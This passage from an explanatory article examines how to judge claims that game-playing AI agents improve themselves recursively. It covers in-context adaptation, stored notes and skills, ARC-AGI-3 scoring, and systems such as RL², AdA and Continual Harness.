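# How to judge claims that game-playing agents improve themselves recursively

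## What recursive self-improvement means for an agent that plays games

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself in ways that make it better at making further changes. The idea began in the 1960s as speculation about machines that design machines. Developers now apply the term to working software, including agents that play games and score higher the longer they play. Whether the term fits such an agent depends on what caused its scores to rise.

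Suppose an agent plays a role-playing game for a hundred hours, and its developers publish a curve on which the score climbs from 200 points to 2,000. Any of several explanations could account for this tenfold gain. The agent may have explored a map and still had the map in view when it scored. It may have written notes after each attempt and read them before the next. The developers may have trained the underlying model on recordings of its play. The agent may have rewritten the procedure by which it learns from a defeat, so that each later defeat taught it more. Or the agent may have stayed the same while the developers repaired the software that reads the screen, or published the best of twenty runs. Rewriting its learning procedure is the obvious candidate for recursive self-improvement, but the curve alone cannot establish that this happened.

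### The parts of the agent

A present-day game agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in text or images and puts out text or actions. Its weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Its context is the text, images and internal state it can use when it acts. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and rules for acting. In a video game, the harness may turn the screen into a written description and the word "left" into a button press. An episode is one stretch of play, from a starting state to a reset of the game. The improver is the procedure that turns experience into changes to the agent, for example by running a training algorithm or by prompting the model after each defeat to write down what went wrong.

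Four letters cover everything about the agent that survives a reset:

Sₜ = (Wₜ, Mₜ, Hₜ, Iₜ)

W stands for the weights, M for the memory kept between episodes, H for the harness code and I for the improver, all after t episodes. The context is missing because a reset clears it. One round of improvement then has the form

Sₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(Sₜ, Eₜ, Xₜ)

where E is the experience from the latest episode and X is whatever arrives from outside, such as an engineer's bug fix. An agent that adapts only during an episode ends with the same S it began with. If M grows while the weights stay fixed, later episodes can go better because of the notes. If W moves, the agent has learned in its weights. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) draws a similar line for robots, between updates to an agent's resources and procedures under a fixed method of adaptation and "meta-improvement", which changes the method.

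*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes changes to four parts of the improver: how the system acquires experience, the feedback it learns from, its learning or search routine, and the gate that determines which candidates it keeps. For a game agent, these correspond to the levels it practises, how it grades an attempt, how it turns attempts into new weights or notes, and the rule for keeping one version over another.

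The four letters stand for parts that overlap in practice. The same language model often plays the game and writes the notes, so W is also part of I. Training that model on the game might make it a better note-writer even though nobody changed the improver's code. Memory can have the same effect if it holds lessons about how to learn. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) allows for this by treating the knowledge an improver gained from earlier repairs as a separate quantity, which an experimenter can withhold. A list of edited files therefore helps describe a change but is not enough to determine which abilities changed.

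### Four questions to put to a claim

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) use four categories for what changed in their census of research on self-improving systems. A task-local correction alters only the current attempt, such as when an agent misjudges a jump and tries again from further back. A persistent change alters something that later tasks use, such as weights, notes, skills or harness code. A structural change alters the improver itself. A criterion change alters whatever judges the attempts or what counts as success, such as when an agent that used to count defeated bosses starts counting rooms visited. A curve that spans a criterion change needs particular care, because the points before and after the change measure different things.

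It can be hard to tell what caused an agent to improve, as an experiment with simulated robots shows. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs for handling objects, ran them in a simulator and repaired them. On layouts the agent had never seen, a repaired version beat a program rewritten from scratch in all eight controlled campaigns. Learning from feedback may not explain this result. When the team allowed for the advantage of making several attempts and keeping the best, the lead fell to five campaigns against three, a split that chance would often produce. A further comparison, in three campaigns, let the agent inherit its previous program without the runtime's feedback on the development layouts. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that the inherited program was the main source of the advantage. With so few campaigns, the estimate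 of each cause's contribution is rough, but a before-and-after score alone could not have separated the causes.

To count as self-improvement, a change must survive a reset and make the agent play better afterwards. Bai and colleagues state flatly that ordinary retrying of an episode is not self-improvement. Persistence alone is not enough either, because a file of notes can survive every reset and still be useless or wrong.

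A steepening score curve is poor evidence that a change makes the next improvement larger or less resource-intensive, since many games award more points for later levels than for early ones. A flat curve is also poor evidence against this, because an agent near the maximum score has little left to gain however well it learns. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a rising score, a better improver and growing improver gains as three separate claims. Testing for a better improver requires an improver comparison, in which the old and new improvers each work on the same starting agent with the same budget. Of the 26 studies in their census that claimed a better improver, only 4 ran this comparison.

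### From Good to "seed AI"

The fourth question is the oldest. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argued that the machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would result (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads this as a claim about feedback in technological development, in which AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure might all take part. Good's argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

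Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the idea its current name and narrowed what it covers. His "seed AI" is a system that starts the process by improving itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his texts of 2001 and 2007 define recursive self-improvement as a system increasing its capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the same period, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

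Both versions assume that the skill being improved is also the skill used to make improvements. In Good's argument, a better designer designs a better designer. Games do not satisfy this assumption by default, because getting better at chess does not make a program better at designing chess programs. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, became a far stronger player under a learning algorithm that its designers had fixed in advance. For a game agent to be recursive in Good's or Yudkowsky's sense, its gains from play must carry over to whatever improves it. This is at least conceivable with a language model, since the same weights may both play the game and revise the agent's notes or code.

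### Looser and stricter uses

AI companies do not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, describes a range of meanings, from any AI feedback on model improvement to AI that does the whole job autonomously. In the same report, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for a while, because people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) likewise lists model-generated training data and models that grade other models' answers as standard building blocks of frontier systems.

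The loose sense has some merit, because it describes real feedback that a definition requiring full autonomy would miss until very late. Its weakness is that almost everything qualifies. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, pointed out in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have used feedback to refine performance for decades. On the loosest reading, any game program that learns by trial and error is recursively self-improving, so the phrase means no more than "learning".

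Researchers who study agents now often use the term in a middle sense, for a loop that repeatedly revises some outside product, such as a skill file or a harness, while the model stays frozen. Bai and colleagues use it this way, but note that the recursion in their system is "over the artifact, not over the author." Version five of a program grows out of version four, but the agent that writes version five is no better at writing than the one that wrote version one. The loop therefore lacks the feedback that Good described. It still does more than retry an episode, because its gains last and later versions inherit them.

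The strict uses of the term come in two kinds, and the first concerns how the system improves itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires a system to revise the mechanism by which it updates itself and use the revised mechanism in later cycles. This rules out standard meta-learning, in which a program learns a good starting point for learning but uses an update rule that its designers chose. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, shares the core idea that an AI improves itself in a way that makes it capable of more improvements.

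The other kind concerns the role people play. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term to a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) requires a system to keep improving without further human help, using only computing power, electricity and data. Bentley thinks a system must also enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. It makes sense for companies and governments to track these abilities, because they affect whether people can still set the pace of AI development.

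Autonomy and recursion can occur separately, however, and in games they usually do. A self-play program may run for days without human intervention and never alter its learning rule. A laboratory whose AI tools help its staff build better AI tools has a recursive process, even though people take part at every step. Because a game supplies its own opponents, levels and scores, autonomy during play is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. The more informative standard for a game agent is whether it modifies itself in ways that make it better at producing further improvements. A claim should also report how much people contributed.

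### A scale and a set of criteria from September 2026

On 10 September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions posted the preprint *The Last AI Built by Humans* on arXiv. It ranks systems on five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention*, a system at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed, and a system at the second level chooses how to upgrade itself. At the middle levels, a system determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the top level, it persistently refines the methods of improvement themselves. Bai and colleagues, who place their own system on the scale, put acquiring experience at level three, so adapting after deployment would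 be level four.

A game-playing agent that trains under a fixed algorithm is at level one. It reaches level two if it decides for itself whether to respond to a defeat with a note, a new script or more practice, and level three if it also chooses which stages of the game to practise. An agent that copes with a patch the publisher releases a year later would be at level four. A level-five agent would revise how it learns from defeats, keep the revision and go on revising.

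The scale shows how much responsibility has passed from engineers to the system. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. The scale is less useful for measuring success, because an agent might rewrite its own learning procedure every night, as level five requires, and make it slightly worse each time. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* therefore grades the evidence separately. Its grades run from machinery that could change the improver, through results without a suitable control, to results from a controlled test.

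*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) that appeared the same month, comes closer to providing a set of tests. It gives criteria for task gains, retained capabilities and improved update procedures, and notes that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. By those criteria, it finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but it finds no demonstration of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey has not yet passed peer review, but its conclusions are consistent with the small number of improver comparisons that Chen and colleagues counted.

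### What "without external input" could mean

Every game-playing agent receives external input, because the game itself is external. Developers sometimes claim that their agent improved without such input, which cannot be literally true. An agent receives at least seven external inputs, and each can raise its score without any change to the improver.

| Input | What it supplies | How it can raise the score |
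|---|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, sometimes a manual | The agent plans from facts it never had to discover |
| Reward | A signal that marks attempts as better or worse | Points for every room, instead of every level, make useful actions easier to find |
| Simulator | Fast, cheap attempts and sometimes saved positions | The agent practises a hard passage thousands of times |
| Pretraining data | Text and images from before the first episode, perhaps including guides to the game | The model recalls a solution that a player published |
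| Compute | More attempts and longer reasoning | The best of many tries exceeds the best of a few |
| Human-written harness | Screen reading, tools, prompts, a place for notes | An engineer repairs a tool halfway through |
| Human choice of version | The run, weights or notes that go forward | Developers keep the lucky runs and drop the rest |

Bai and colleagues, whose robots also learn in a simulator, avoid the phrases "zero data" and "from scratch" for this reason. They count the model's pretraining, the simulator's responses and the automatic check for success as inputs, even though no person demonstrated the tasks.

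Some narrower readings of the phrase are true of real systems. It may mean that the agent saw no records of human play, or that nobody edited the agent between the first and last episodes, so that X stayed empty. It may also mean that no person chose which version to keep. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an agent can run unedited for a month on a model whose training text included walkthroughs of the game, and an engineer can choose the published result from ten training runs of a program that never saw a human move. People also make choices earlier in the process. A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

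*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a report on a system that its developers call recursively self-improving, concludes that "no loop creates capability", so every real addition comes from outside the loop. For games, that seems either too strong or just a matter of how one describes the result. A program given only the rules and a lot of compute can find strategies that no human ever recorded. One can say that the compute extracted strategies the rules already contained, or that the program created them, and no experiment would distinguish the two descriptions. The report's more useful claim is that a system can improve itself only as far as it can verify its results. Games with a clear score are close to ideal for verification, which is one reason improvement loops work so well in them.

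Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is, and for a game agent that has to be settled before the run starts. If the self is the state S, an engineer's repair to the harness is outside help, but if it includes the development team, any progress the team makes is self-improvement. Costs also depend on where this boundary is drawn. Five of the seven robot skills that Bai and colleagues finished cost between $4.29 and $8.22 each in model use, but the average over all seven was $55 with the thirteen failed campaigns included.

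## Learning within a single episode

An agent can play far better after an hour than in its first minute even if its weights, saved notes, harness and improver don't change. The gain then comes only from its context.

### How play improves while the weights stay fixed

Suppose an agent starts a puzzle game that has no instructions. On the first turn it has one image and no information about the buttons. It presses left, and the next image shows a red block one cell further left. The harness adds the button press and the new image to the context. On the second turn the model computes its action from both images and the press between them, so it can treat the red block as the thing it controls. Twenty turns later the context also records a collision with a wall, a door that opened when the block touched a yellow tile, and perhaps the model's written guess that yellow tiles open doors. When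 a second door appears, the model moves the block toward the nearest yellow tile.

In symbols, with t now counting turns, the history is

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

where o stands for an observation and a for an action. The agent picks its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the history and the weights:

aₜ ~ π(a | hₜ, W)

The function π, called the policy, stays the same on every turn because W does, and only h grows. The agent's behaviour improves because π receives more information about the game. Clearing h returns the agent to its original behaviour.

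The mechanism works only if the weights use the history well. A badly trained network could receive the same images and keep walking into the wall.

### Training an agent to adapt

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained this ability directly in *RL²*. They applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's weights so that it earns more reward, to a recurrent neural network. This kind of network keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. At each step the network received its observation, its last action, the reward and a signal showing whether the attempt had ended. The team kept the hidden state between attempts at the same task and cleared it when a new task began.

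The training goal was the total reward over all attempts at a task. A network that spends part of its first attempt exploring can gain more reward on the second than it lost on the first, so training favours networks that explore and then use what they find. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of work, describes the result as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state. After training ends, only the hidden state continues to adapt.

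One test used slot machines with unknown odds, where a player must divide its pulls between trying machines and using the best one so far. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index after training to imitate it, so the shortfall came from the slow training algorithm and not from the network's capacity to adapt.

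A second test is closer to a video game. The network had to find a target in a small maze from a first-person view, then started again in the same maze. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second route was no longer than the first. In larger mazes than it had trained on, that share was 71.4%. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs. Sometimes the network did not retain the target's location and searched for it again.

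DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their agent, AdA, played in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with hidden rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and leave a purple cube. To reach its goal, the agent had to find out which objects to combine and which combinations led to a dead end. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The agent had one to six attempts at each training task and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

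The team used an automatic curriculum to pick tasks at the edge of the agent's ability from a pool of 25 billion. They replaced the plain recurrent network, which failed to adapt in this world, with a Transformer, a network that can directly access stored parts of its past.

AdA scored higher with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 tasks outside its training set, with no change to its weights. Its first-attempt scores matched those of an agent trained only on single attempts, which rules out AdA having improved merely because it started badly. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's median score rose with extra attempts about as steeply as that of human players. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People also solved some tasks that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, which requires the player to move one object with another, a situation that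 almost never arose in training.

Today's language models acquire the ability to learn within an episode less directly, from training on text and many kinds of task. During play the mechanism is the same, but the history may also include the model's own reasoning.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently an agent learns a game it has never seen. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo an action or click on a cell. The prompt says that the agent is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided making them resemble existing games, so recall from training should help less than in chess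 or Pokémon.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial that introduces the basic interaction, and later levels require the player to combine what earlier levels introduced. An agent that forgets the rules from level 1 has to rediscover them on level 4.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The often repeated statement that humans solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold, not that a typical person finishes them all. Each tester played a game once, with no instructions. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline at the upper median of the action counts of the testers who completed it. If four people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

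The benchmark's measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the baseline for level l is hₗ actions and the agent completes it in aₗ actions, the paper's formula for the level score is

sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ)²

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Squaring the ratio penalises blind search, which may eventually finish a level but takes many more actions than a person would.

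A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with weight wₗ = l, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. For an agent that completes the first k of n levels,

game score = min[ (w₁ + … + wₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ), (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) ]

The first term caps the score by the share of weighted levels completed. The total RHAE is the mean over all games. Here is an invented agent that finishes four levels out of five:

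| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.5625 | 3 | 1.6875 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.25 and the weights add up to 15, so the weighted average is 6.25/15, or 41.7%. This is below the cap of 10/15, or 66.7%, so the game score is 41.7%. The paper's examples also use five levels, although its design rules require at least six. The formula works for any number of levels.

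The paper's formula and text give different maximum scores for a level finished very quickly. If the agent had finished level 4 in 20 actions, the formula as printed would cap the ratio at 1.15 and then square it, giving a level score of 1.3225. The text puts the maximum level score at 115%, as does ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The game score would be 50.3% under the printed formula and 45.7% with the 115% maximum. The foundation probably intends the 115% maximum, since two descriptions support it. Older scores also need care, because ARC Prize previously used the second-best human as the baseline and capped levels at 1.0.

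RHAE counts actions but not computation, so an agent may reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score. It also combines actions used to find out the rules with actions used to carry out a plan, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) distinguishes. A low count may mean that the agent learned quickly, or that it guessed the rules correctly from the first image. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% does not represent average human performance. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

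The invented agent shows why it is hard to infer learning from a score. It took 40 actions on every level, but it went from a quarter as efficient as people to equally efficient. It may have learned the game, or the later levels may have been harder for people than for the agent. Changing how much of the history the agent keeps is a more direct test of learning.

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character or more per cell, the limit allowed about 42 frames at most. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product,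 and the result does not show the effect of either change alone because both were made together. It is still good evidence that a large part of the model's play depended on what remained in its context.

An agent can also change its weights during a game. Blind Squirrel, which came second in the benchmark's 2025 preview competition, retrained a small neural network whenever its score improved, so its gains within a game came partly from weight updates.

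### Where an episode ends

Suppose an agent discovers on level 1 of an ARC-AGI-3 game that clicking a blue square rotates a bar, writes this down, and uses the note on level 5. Whether it learned within an episode or across episodes depends on what counts as an episode, even though the agent, the note and the score are the same either way. If the whole game is one episode, the note is part of that episode's history, so the agent learned within it. But if each level is an episode, the agent carried the note across four episode boundaries and therefore learned across episodes.

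Researchers define the boundaries of an episode differently. RL² and AdA both use repeated attempts with a memory that persists between them, but the two teams use opposite names for the parts of this structure, as the Adaptive Agents Team point out in a footnote.

| Work | One attempt, from start to restart | The series over which memory lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
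| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode |

A claim that an agent "improves across episodes" would thus mean, in the first vocabulary, that it uses memory in the ordinary way and, in the second, that it does something neither agent can do. The word "reset" is also ambiguous. In ARC-AGI-3, a reset command restarts only the current level if the agent has acted in it, and the whole game if it has not, according to ARC Prize's technical documentation. Neither reset necessarily clears the agent's context, which the harness controls.

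For ARC-AGI-3, the whole game is the better choice of episode. Its levels were designed as a sequence, and human testers kept their memories between levels and after restarting a level. ARC Prize's testing policy likewise lets a model in the standard harness keep notes of its choosing throughout a game. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the same boundary when it classes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of adaptation within a task. An agent that finishes a game and starts it again with its notes has carried them into a new episode.

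Some games have no natural boundary between episodes. A role-playing game may run for weeks without a restart, while the harness summarises old history dozens of times. A developer can report this run as a single episode, or as dozens of episodes of cumulative learning by counting each summary as a boundary. Readers can compare such reports only if developers specify what they cleared, when, and what the agent kept.

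### Whether adaptation in context is self-improvement

Karten's *Continual Harness* applies the term "self-improving" to an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 using a fixed model. One can reasonably argue that the term should also cover adaptation in the context alone. The hidden state in RL² holds the working state of a learning algorithm, and on the slot machines that algorithm did about as well as expert-designed methods. On one of the hand-written XLand tasks, AdA performed nearly as well after eight attempts as a version whose weights had been trained further on such tasks. If adapting in context and training the weights lead to similar play, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them improvement. Adaptation in context can also last a long time, because it remains until somebody clears the context.

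The opposing view is that the agent only uses an ability fixed during training. The weights determine how it will respond to every history, including those in which it discovers something. Some of the evidence fits this view well. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on two attempts per maze, and when they allowed it five, its average route got no shorter after the second. AdA's failure on Spacer Tool also matches a gap in its training. But AdA kept improving with up to 13 attempts after training on at most six, so its improvement was not limited to the number of attempts it had in training.

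Like AdA, AlphaZero learned under a fixed rule, and it clearly became better at chess, so the opposing view is not a reason to deny that any improvement occurred. But AlphaZero kept its trained weights, whereas AdA starts every new task with the same weights and an empty memory, so it is no more capable on its thousandth task than on its first. If a change must survive a reset to count as self-improvement, AdA learns but does not improve itself. A wider definition could count the adaptation as self-improvement, but this would not support a claim that the agent's improver got better.

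An agent could in principle become a better learner during an episode. ARC Prize reports that in one game, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, controls and planned moves, and used it in its notes. If such a shorthand helped the agent work out later rules with fewer exploratory actions, the agent would have improved how it learned until the context was cleared. ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot show whether this happened, because later levels reuse earlier rules and would need less exploration anyway. ARC Prize says it is still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement for its next benchmarks.

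## Notes and skills an agent writes for itself while its weights stay fixed

An agent can save notes or programs outside its context so that some of what it learned remains after the harness clears the context. When the harness loads them again, the agent plays differently with the same weights, because the model receives its own earlier notes along with the latest image of the game.

### Lessons and programs

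Two systems from 2023 established the main forms of this method. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, has a language model write a reflection after a failed or low-scoring attempt and retrieves it in later tasks. If a game character drowns while crossing a lake, for example, the agent might write "fetch the raft from the north shore first" and read this before it tries again. Voyager, a Minecraft agent by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, stores programs that worked, so it can reuse its code for crafting a pickaxe whenever it needs another.

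A written lesson is flexible because the model reinterprets it at each use and may adapt it to a new situation, such as a lake without a raft. A program saves the model from working out the steps again, but repeats any mistake it contains. Neither form ensures that the content is correct. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Agents Remember?* that Reflexion keeps its reflections without testing where they apply or whether they damage behaviour that already worked.

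### How Continual Harness works

Continual Harness, a 2026 system built by Karten's team, stores both lessons and programs and also revises the agent's instructions. It has four components that can change during play. The examples in this table are invented and continue the puzzle game with the red block and the yellow tiles.

| Component | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Current strategy, open hypotheses, planned experiments, known ways to fail | "Find out whether yellow tiles open every door" |
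| Memory | Facts and possible rules, each with a confidence from 1 (untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed) | "Yellow tiles open doors: 4, confirmed once" |
| Skills | Python programs that read the current observation and return a result or press buttons | A program that moves the red block to a chosen tile |
| Subagents | Helpers that handle a longer subtask in a context of their own | A helper that explores one room and reports back |

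If p, m, k and g stand for the prompt, memory, skills and subagents, the stored material at step t is

zₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, kₜ, gₜ)

and the agent chooses its action by the rule

aₜ ~ π(a | oₜ, zₜ, W)

An agent that learns only in context chooses each action based on the whole history of play. Here the agent instead uses the current observation o and its stored notes and skills z, which are much shorter than that history. If the agent sees the same room at action 50 and again at action 900, the image and the weights are identical, but by action 900 z may contain the rule about yellow tiles and a program that uses it, so the agent can go straight to the door. The formula is slightly simplified, because the harness also includes some recent history in the prompt and gives only an overview of the stored entries.

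Two model calls edit z. The orchestrator, which picks the next step, has tools to create and change memory entries, skills and subagents between moves. The Refiner is a separate call to a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. It rereads the raw record of play, looks for rules that the record supports, and rewrites all four components without restarting the game. In the puzzle game, the record might show that the block touched three yellow tiles and only two doors opened. The Refiner could then narrow the rule in memory, correct the program that relied on it, and add to the prompt an experiment with the third door.

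### Results in Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

The first experiments used Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald, which are long role-playing games. Continual Harness began with no memory, hand-made tools or game-specific software. According to Karten's team, it reached early and middle milestones in both games about as efficiently as a hand-built harness. This suggests that an agent can write much of the support that engineers would otherwise supply, at least for the first part of a long game. The result is weaker evidence that the agent discovered how to play, since the model may have recalled published guides.

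The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, which reduces this problem. The team ran Continual Harness once on each of the 25 public games, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For comparison, they ran Hermes, another harness that can save skills, with the same model, comparable prompts and a matched interface.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |
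| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, as a multiple of the human baseline | 1.48 | 15.30 |
| When a game stopped | Over 5 times the human baseline on a level, 5,000 actions in total, or $100 | 10,000 actions |

Continual Harness completed fewer levels but scored more than twice as high, because Relative Human Action Efficiency squares the ratio of human to agent actions. A level completed in 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline scores about 46%, while one that takes 15.30 times as many scores about 0.4%.

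The different stopping rules account for some of the gap in actions and cost. Continual Harness's game ended once it used more than five times the human baseline number of actions on a level, so no completed level could raise its average much above five. Hermes could finish a level at thirty times the baseline, and that level counted towards its average. The $100 limit per game also kept Continual Harness to roughly $2,500 for the 25 games, while Hermes spent $227 per game on average. The stopping rules do not explain the gap in score, because extra actions could only help Hermes finish more levels, and finishing a level never lowers a score.

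Each game was run only once, so a second set of runs could produce a noticeably different score gap. Still, luck alone seems unlikely to explain the 12.29-point gap. Each of the 25 games can move the average by at most 4 points, so a gap that large requires differences in at least four games.

Karten's team attributes most of the difference to saved skills and the Refiner. Saved skills issued 62% of Continual Harness's actions, and more than 80% in some of its best games. Hermes also wrote useful programs, including some that found paths or read the grid, but it rarely saved them. Of its 18,717 tool calls, 86% ran code and about 13 (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory. In one game, lp85, the Refiner wrote most of the memory entries early on and the agent later cleared levels with far fewer actions, which fits this explanation.

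The explanation is plausible, but the two harnesses also differ in how they assemble prompts and which tools they offer, so the comparison does not isolate this cause. The 62% figure measures how the agent issued its actions, not how many points the skills earned, because one call to a skill can press a button dozens of times. A more direct test would compare Continual Harness's normal scores with its scores when the Refiner is switched off or its skills are deleted after each level.

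ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the result under 18 June 2026. Scores on the public games are self-reported, and ARC Prize does not normally verify them. Within six weeks, the list had three entries at 99% or above, and baseline1 ($400) and Retrodict ($654) cost less than Continual Harness. TELL, an older entry that keeps confirmed knowledge in one text file during a single conversation, reached 43.9% in April for $1,406. Readers cannot use the list to rank the methods, because the entries may use different models and developers could study the public games beforehand. But the other high scores make it hard to argue that Continual Harness scored well because its four-part design is unusually powerful.

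### Which parts improved

Continual Harness modifies itself because a model running inside the agent rewrites the agent's prompt, notes and programs. The harness stores these changes outside the context, so they outlast it. The ARC-AGI-3 run provides less evidence about later episodes, because the agent received no prior information and played each game once. Notes from early levels could therefore help only on later levels of the same game. If a whole game counts as one episode, the result is evidence of learning within an episode with the help of stored notes.

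The model's weights stay fixed, and the Refiner can rewrite the four components in z but not its own instructions or schedule. Karten's team changed the Refiner's procedure between the Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3 experiments. They made it run after each completed level and each game over, in addition to its regular intervals, and added the confidence ratings to memory. They also changed when the harness rebuilds its prompt. In the notation for a round of improvement, these edits belong to X, the outside input. The team lists better auditing of evidence by the Refiner as a next step for their own research, so people would be making that improvement too.

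The orchestrator also writes skills and memories, so it is part of the improver too. The Refiner can rewrite the orchestrator's system prompt, which can include advice on using tools and planning experiments. An edit such as "test a rule on two objects before saving it" could make the orchestrator's later notes more reliable. Continual Harness could therefore improve itself recursively, even with a fixed Refiner.

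As with GPT-6 Astra's shorthand, the published scores cannot show whether the agent ever did this, but an improver comparison could. Researchers would take the system prompts from the start and end of a run, remove facts about the game from both, and give each to a separate agent with empty memory playing the same unfamiliar game. If the later prompt led to better notes and skills on the same budget, the original agent would have improved part of its improver.

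*Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) changes the improver more directly, by training a separate model to propose harness edits. That model learns from the results of earlier edits, while the model that solves the tasks stays fixed. Neither model's weights change at test time, so the improver is trained beforehand but not during use. Continual Harness does not train its Refiner even beforehand and, on the evidence so far, belongs with the loops that Bai and colleagues describe, which improve a product but not the improver.

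### How stored lessons do harm

A note that helped an agent once can make it worse elsewhere. Tang and colleagues examined this in a diagnostic study of agents that work with websites, apps and other software instead of games. After each completed episode, the agent wrote a lesson in its own words. The team added the lesson to the agent's memory and compared the agent with and without it on four groups of cases. The game examples here are again invented and use the lesson "yellow tiles open doors".

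| Case group | What it contains | Game example |
|---|---|---|
| Source replay | The original episode and slight variations of it | The same level with the block starting one cell to the left |
| Near transfer | Different tasks where the same lesson should help | A new level where a yellow tile opens a door |
| Boundary contrast | Tasks that look similar but where the lesson does not apply | A level where yellow tiles are traps |
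| Archived success | Tasks the agent could already solve | An earlier level with a short route that avoids the tiles |

For a lesson u and a group of cases C, the effect of the lesson is

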